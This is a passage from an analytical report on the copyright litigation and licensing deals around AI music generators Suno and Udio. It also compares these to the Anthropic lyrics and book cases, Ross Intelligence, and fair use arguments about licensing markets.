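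Suno objected that this was a "too-familiar page from the standard playbook" of large rights holders, who sue over a few works and then multiply the number just before evidence-gathering ends. The labels blamed Suno for the delay because it had refused to hand over the data. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI* reported both arguments. It also reported that on 29 June Alvin Hellerstein, the judge in the Udio case, had refused a similar request from Sony, a ruling that helped Suno.

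F. Dennis Saylor, the judge in Massachusetts, issued two orders on 18 August. In one, he refused to let the labels add the recordings, because they would bring "complexity and delay" and Suno was entitled to a timely decision on fair use. He suggested that the labels bring a separate suit. In the other, he let them add the stream-ripping claim they had first raised in September 2025.

Suno told the labels in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with free tools such as YT-DLP, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. The parties still dispute whether those tools violate section 1201 by bypassing a control on access to the recordings. Judge Saylor found the claim plausible but wrote that he needed evidence of how the tools and YouTube's protection work, because the tools might reach the files by authorised means. In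 its answer of 1 September, Suno again admitted the downloads and questioned whether the labels have standing to sue over them.

The labels took up Saylor's suggestion on 18 September and filed a second suit over 60,202 recordings, again alleging copying and stream ripping. PayAuthors, a website that tracks copyright cases, describes the suit in *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Statutory damages at the maximum rate would exceed $9 billion.

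The new suit also covers the licensed models. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports the labels' argument that Suno found "a roundabout way" to train v6 on unlicensed music. The labels may mean the technical lessons and user preferences that, as Brody had told Axios, v6 drew from Suno's old models. Those preferences concern songs that the disputed models generated. If that is the argument, it will be harder to prove than the original claim, because a record of which song a user preferred contains none of the labels' audio. But if it succeeded, a company could not clear itself of past infringement just by training a new model on licensed music.

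Suno answered the labels' second suit on 20 October, again admitting that it used YouTube audio and pleading fair use and copyright misuse, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Ten days later it asked Judge Saylor to pause that suit until he rules on fair use in the first. Suno argued that the first case may settle the main questions in both: whether the training was fair use, whether the labels can rely on harm from a flood of AI music, and whether section 1201 covers YouTube's cipher, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

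On the same day, Saylor postponed the deadlines in the first case. Expert reports are now due from 28 January 2027, and motions on fair use are due on 22 June 2027 instead of 9 April. The other side then gets time to respond, so a ruling is unlikely before the second half of 2027, more than three years after the labels sued.

### Why Universal has not settled with Suno

Besides Universal's objection to downloads, money may be an obstacle. AI Law Wiki's *News UMG Sony Suno Settlement Impasse April 2026* (2026) cites a Digital Music News report that Universal and Suno were deadlocked over fees and equity. A wiki entry is weak evidence, but a dispute over equity is plausible because Warner reportedly took a stake in Suno in 2025. Suno's valuation has since more than doubled, so Universal would now be asking for a much more valuable stake.

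According to Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026), the labels expanded their lawsuit partly in the hope that stronger claims and a possible $9 billion bill would push Suno to take licences and change its business. The stream-ripping claim could also weaken Suno's fair use defence if the labels can show that Suno's copies were pirated, like the books in the Anthropic case.

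Suno also has reasons not to settle. It has new funding and a licensed product, and a win on fair use would greatly reduce what it owes for its old models. The delay to 2027 gives it more time to earn money from v6 before the court rules.

### Sony against Udio

Sony is the only major label still suing Udio, and its case has followed almost the same course. Sony analysed Udio's training data and found hundreds of thousands of its own recordings. After Judge Hellerstein refused to let Sony add some of them to its first suit, it filed a second on 20 July, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again, asserting over 30,000 recordings*.

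| | Universal and Sony v. Suno | Sony v. Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings in the first suit | 560 | 333 |
| Recordings the labels asked to add | 61,026 | 30,442 |
| Judge's refusal | 18 August 2026 | 29 June 2026 |
| Recordings in the second suit | 60,202 | 30,117 |
| Second suit filed | 18 September 2026 | 20 July 2026 |

Udio admits that it took audio from YouTube for training but says this was fair use. Its settlements with Universal and Warner ended their claims, but Sony is still pursuing its own. Sony argues that Udio's new licences, which it calls a "belated embrace of licensing", show that Udio knew it needed permission.

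### The Munich ruling and other claims

Suno lost its first major copyright ruling in Germany on 31 July 2026, when the Munich Regional Court held that it had infringed copyright by training on compositions from the repertoire of GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers. Kyncl said the decision "effectively confirmed" Warner's strategy of moving Suno to licensed models. Suno disagrees with the ruling and is considering its options, according to a caption in Schwarzkopp (2026), *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*, in the German trade magazine MusikWoche. The judgment threatens Suno's business in a large market but has limited bearing on the American cases, since German law has no general fair use defence. It also concerns compositions, while Universal and Sony's American suits concern recordings.

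Suno faces four more claims. The Danish society Koda sued in November 2025, and the publisher Round Hill sued in August 2026 for damages that it says could exceed $1 billion. In September, the Canadian society SOCAN brought a claim in Canada's Federal Court, and the singer Jason Isbell and three other artists filed a proposed class action over the use of their names and likenesses.

A separate proposed class action by the country singer Tony Justice goes further than the major labels' suits by alleging that songs generated by Suno themselves infringe copyright. In August, Judge Saylor allowed that claim and one for stream ripping to proceed, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported. He found the allegations sufficient but did not decide whether they were true. If Justice can prove that the generated songs infringe, that will undermine Suno's argument that its finished songs are lawful, even if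 training is fair use.

Suno's licences, like MP3.com's in 2000, protect it only against the companies that signed them. In November 2026, other companies with rights to the music of Elvis Presley and Eminem filed new suits against Suno, according to *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026).

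## Whether the deals are a template for other disputes over training data

Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, has called the company's partnerships a "blueprint". *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* (Angelo, 2026) described licences of this kind as a way to turn AI music companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot and faces five lawsuits from music companies, argues instead that training is fair use and needs no licence. The deals look like a workable template where a few companies own most of the works and the AI firm sells a competing product, but they are a poor template for chatbots, whose developers use text from millions of owners.

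### The Napster comparison

Suno has a fair use argument that Napster lacked, because Suno's users get new recordings rather than copies of the labels' own. The stream-ripping claim is closer to cases like Napster's, since it concerns how Suno obtained the labels' recordings.

Labels also have less bargaining power over AI training than over streaming. Spotify needed nearly all the big labels because listeners want particular songs, and it needs permission for every play. No single catalogue is essential for training a model. Suno built v6 without Universal or Sony and considers it better than its older models, so Universal's refusal hurts Suno less than it would have hurt Spotify. Udio depends more on the labels because it plans to sell remixes of particular songs and can license those songs only from their owners.

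Napster and MP3.com got their licences after judges ruled against them. Universal and Warner settled without a ruling on fair use, so the price of their licences reflects a guess about how a court would rule. If Judge Saylor finds in 2027 that Suno's training was fair use, later developers will have much less reason to pay for training data, though they would still need permission to sell remixes of a recording. YouTube in 2006 is a better comparison than Napster, because the labels took money and equity from it before any court had ruled on its liability to them.

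Suno has also done far better than Napster or MP3.com, and even Udio survives, though it has no licensed product on sale. Other AI companies did not survive being sued. Ross Intelligence, a legal search start-up, closed in early 2021, less than a year after the publisher Thomson Reuters sued it and more than five years before an appeals court ruled on whether its training was fair use. Suno's investors were willing to fund it through the litigation, which probably mattered more than anything in the law.

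The RIAA uses the Napster comparison for a different purpose. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies (Updated)* reports that, in a dispute over song lyrics, the RIAA and other groups pointed out that "pirate" services had also asked courts to choose between innovation and copyright, and had lost. This is a fair answer to the claim that new technology deserves special treatment, but it does not help much with fair use, because Napster lost for giving people access to whole songs.

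### Why a defendant settles

Statutory damages put heavy pressure on a young company. The table takes the 560 recordings in the labels' first complaint against Suno and the 61,026 they later tried to add. It multiplies each number by $150,000, the ceiling for wilful infringement, and by $3,000, roughly what Anthropic agreed to pay authors for each book. The last column uses an invented 40 per cent chance that Suno loses, so its results are only illustrative.

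| Recordings | Amount per recording | Total if Suno loses | Total weighted by a 40% chance of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | $3,000 | $1.7 million | $0.7 million |
| 560 | $150,000 | $84 million | $34 million |
| 61,026 | $3,000 | $183 million | $73 million |
| 61,026 | $150,000 | About $9.2 billion | About $3.7 billion |

Even the maximum statutory damages for the original 560 recordings would not have bankrupted Suno, since they came to about a third of the $250 million it raised in November 2025. The danger was that the labels would add more recordings, as they had said in 2024 they would. The maximum for 61,026 recordings is well above Suno's latest valuation of $5.4 billion. Judge Saylor kept those recordings out of the first case, but the labels' second suit covers nearly as many.

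A court would be unlikely to award the maximum for every recording. In MP3.com's case, Judge Rakoff awarded $25,000 per CD, a sixth of the ceiling, and counted each CD as one work however many songs it held. At $25,000 each, 61,026 works would still come to $1.5 billion. A start-up's investors cannot treat that as an ordinary business cost, because a single bad verdict could make their shares worthless. They may sensibly pay more than the weighted average to remove the risk.

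The labels also have reason to settle, because a fair use ruling against them would deny them damages and remove much of the value of any training licence they hoped to sell afterwards. By settling, Warner got a revenue share and, reportedly, equity in a fast-growing company.

The same threat has less effect on a very large developer. Sony's and Warner's publishing companies sued Anthropic around the end of August 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*). They complained that Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors was too small to deter a company with "a staggering $2-trillion-dollar valuation", a reference to its target for a stock-market listing. The settlement was less than 0.1% of that valuation. An earlier group of publishers wants more than $3 billion over some 20,000 works, a sum that would threaten Suno's existence but not Anthropic's.

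### Anthropic's settlement with authors

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit brought by book authors, ended in the best-known payment over AI training data rather than a licence. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, as was scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not (Loeb & Loeb, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, 2025). Anthropic settled that September. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company agreed to destroy the pirated files and that the court gave final approval in July 2026.

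Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement covered only past conduct involving about half a million books, so it did not give the company permission to train on them in future. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could buy a copy of each book and train on that. The settlement therefore paid authors for the piracy but gave them no continuing share of Claude's revenue.

A class action is also a difficult way to grant licences. Judge Chin rejected Google's books settlement because it would have bound authors who had never agreed to it. Paying a large class for past copying avoids that problem. Universal and Warner could go further and license Udio and Suno because each controls a huge catalogue and can sign for it. Authors who opted out of the Anthropic settlement are still suing, and Anthropic says their amended claims came too late, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims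 Fall Flat*.

### How licences become evidence

Each signed licence helps other copyright owners argue, under the fourth fair use factor, that unlicensed training costs them a fee. Opponents reply that this argument is circular, because a judge who counts the lost fee as harm has already assumed the owner was entitled to it.

The judges in the two main book cases accepted the reply. Alsup agreed that a market for training licences might develop but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to it. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. He also refused to count lost training fees, because otherwise the fourth factor would favour the copyright owner in every case. He found the use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had produced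 no evidence of it, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026).

Chhabria and Alsup disagreed about another kind of harm, that AI-generated works will flood the market. Chhabria thought this argument would often defeat fair use if copyright owners brought evidence. Alsup compared it to complaining that schools teach children to write. For the labels suing Suno, Chhabria's view of market flooding is more promising than the argument about lost fees, and they have made a similar claim since 2024. Their evidence is mixed so far, because Deezer has many AI tracks but people rarely play them.

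The US Copyright Office was more sympathetic to owners in its May 2025 report on AI training. It concluded that some training may be fair use and some may not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) noted. The Office thought that unlicensed training should count against the developer under the fourth factor if licences are available or likely to become available, but that there is no market to harm if licensing is impractical. It also used music as an example, saying that a company that trains on recordings to generate recordings is aiming at the same audience. Judges may find the report persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

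In September 2026 copyright owners won the first federal appeal over AI training. Editors at Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service had written summaries of court decisions, which Ross Intelligence used to train its search engine. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that this was not fair use (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*). The judges called the use "minimally transformative at best" because Ross was building a direct competitor to Westlaw, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled* (2026). They also found that a market for licensing the summaries as training data was "rapidly developing", in a passage that Mills quotes, and that a lack of licences to outside companies did not disprove that such a market existed.

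The Third Circuit's ruling against Ross is narrower than Mills's headline that fair use is blocked wherever licensing markets exist. The judges stressed that Ross's system produced no new expression and could only return passages from existing court decisions. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, still sees a warning for generative AI, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. The ruling does not bind the courts in Massachusetts, New York or California that are hearing the music cases.

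Whether lost licence fees count against an AI company depends largely on whether the training was transformative. In 1994 the Second Circuit counted such fees against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, because publishers already sold photocopying licences and the copying added nothing new. Courts have been much less willing to count them when a use is transformative. Suno serves the same market as the music it copied, which makes it similar to Ross, but its model produces something new, as Anthropic's does. The Warner and Universal deals will therefore help the remaining labels most if they first persuade the judge that the training was not transformative.

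Sony's argument about Udio's "belated embrace of licensing" is weaker. The Supreme Court said in its 1994 decision on transformative use that asking for a licence does not count against fair use, since a company may only want to avoid a lawsuit. Three major labels had sued Udio, and it might have owed more than it could pay. The deals are better evidence against the defence that licensing enough music to train a model is impossible, since Suno has now done so.

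### Whether the path is spreading

Universal's September 2026 agreement with ElevenLabs is the best recent evidence that music licensing is spreading. ElevenLabs said it was its first deal with a major label. But the agreement did not settle a lawsuit, and the planned remix platform will be separate from ElevenLabs' existing music generator. ElevenLabs' approach is closer to Apple's in 2003 than to Suno's, because it is getting permission before the product launches.

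Owners of text have signed licences too. HarperCollins agreed in 2024 to license books to an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, for $5,000 a title over three years, with half going to each author who opted in. The *New York Times* licensed its journalism to Amazon in May 2025 for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. Neither deal ended a lawsuit. The *Times* had sued OpenAI and Microsoft seventeen months before the Amazon deal, but it was not suing Amazon.

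The lyrics cases against Anthropic are stronger evidence that the music deals do not transfer easily, because many of the same owners are suing. Universal's publishing arm, Concord and ABKCO sued in October 2023 over about 500 songs and brought a second suit in January 2026. BMG, which licenses music to Suno, is also suing Anthropic. Warner's publishing arm is suing too, although Warner's deals with Suno and Udio cover compositions.

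The first case is the furthest along. In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that neither Claude's training on 499 songs nor its reproduction of their lyrics was fair use (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had trained Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted works, that this was fair use, and that users were responsible for any lyrics Claude produced (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

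Judge Lee had been cautious about the argument from lost fees. In March 2025 she refused to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics, and said the publishers wanted her to "define the contours of a licensing market" while fair use was unsettled, as Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters. She heard the fair use motions on 21 October 2026 but did not rule that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that she seemed open to Anthropic's defence. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that at another hearing nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about Claude's outputs. Neither hearing is a good basis for predicting the result.

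On 4 November she dismissed claims in the publishers' second suit, which covers more than 20,000 songs, but let the publishers amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The decision probably did not cover training, because in August Anthropic had challenged only the claims about Claude's outputs and the removal of copyright information. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had contested a claim that he was personally liable for downloading pirated works, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss* (2026), which describes both challenges. BMG's case will also run into 2027, with a hearing on Anthropic's partial motion to dismiss set for 24 February, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026).

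### What makes music unusual

The three major labels control most of the recordings people listen to, so a developer can cover much of the market with three contracts, although it still needs licences from publishers and independent labels. No three companies could license a comparable share of the world's books, photographs or web pages.

Recordings are also easy to trace with audio fingerprinting. A court can count the matches, and the two sides can bargain over the number. Books have titles and registration numbers, which helped in the Anthropic settlement. But much of the text on the web has been copied, edited and reposted so often that even finding its owner is hard.

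Finally, Suno's songs compete directly with the labels' songs for listeners and royalties. This strengthens the labels' case on market harm and gives them a reason to want control over the product as well as money.

The dispute over lyrics suggests that concentrated ownership and traceable works are not enough to produce a deal. A few large publishers own many of the best-known songs, and lyrics are easy to search for, yet Anthropic has not settled. Most people do not use Claude as a replacement for a song, and lyrics are a tiny part of its training data. If Anthropic accepted that it needed a licence for lyrics, it would also invite claims from the owners of everything else it had used. Suno faced less of this risk because nearly all its likely claimants are in the music business.

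### Large catalogues and rich developers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has argued that if training requires licences, only the richest companies will be able to build AI models. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) supports Anthropic in the lyrics case. Suno's history fits EFF's argument fairly well, since it signed with Warner only after raising hundreds of millions of dollars. A newcomer that had to pay for licences first might never have attracted investors. Small rights holders could also lose, since a developer can get more music from one contract with Warner than from thousands with individual musicians.

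Supporters of licensing can point to Klay, a much smaller start-up that had signed with all three major labels by November 2025, before it opened a service. Independent labels can negotiate together through Merlin, and Suno's deal with Believe lets some self-releasing musicians take part. The Copyright Office favoured letting voluntary licensing develop and said collective licences could help where individual deals prove impractical. Letting AI companies train on music without paying would not help small musicians much, since they would receive nothing.

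These replies work better for music than for text. At HarperCollins' price of $5,000 a title, licensing half a million books for three years would cost $2.5 billion, which Anthropic or Google could pay but a university laboratory could not.
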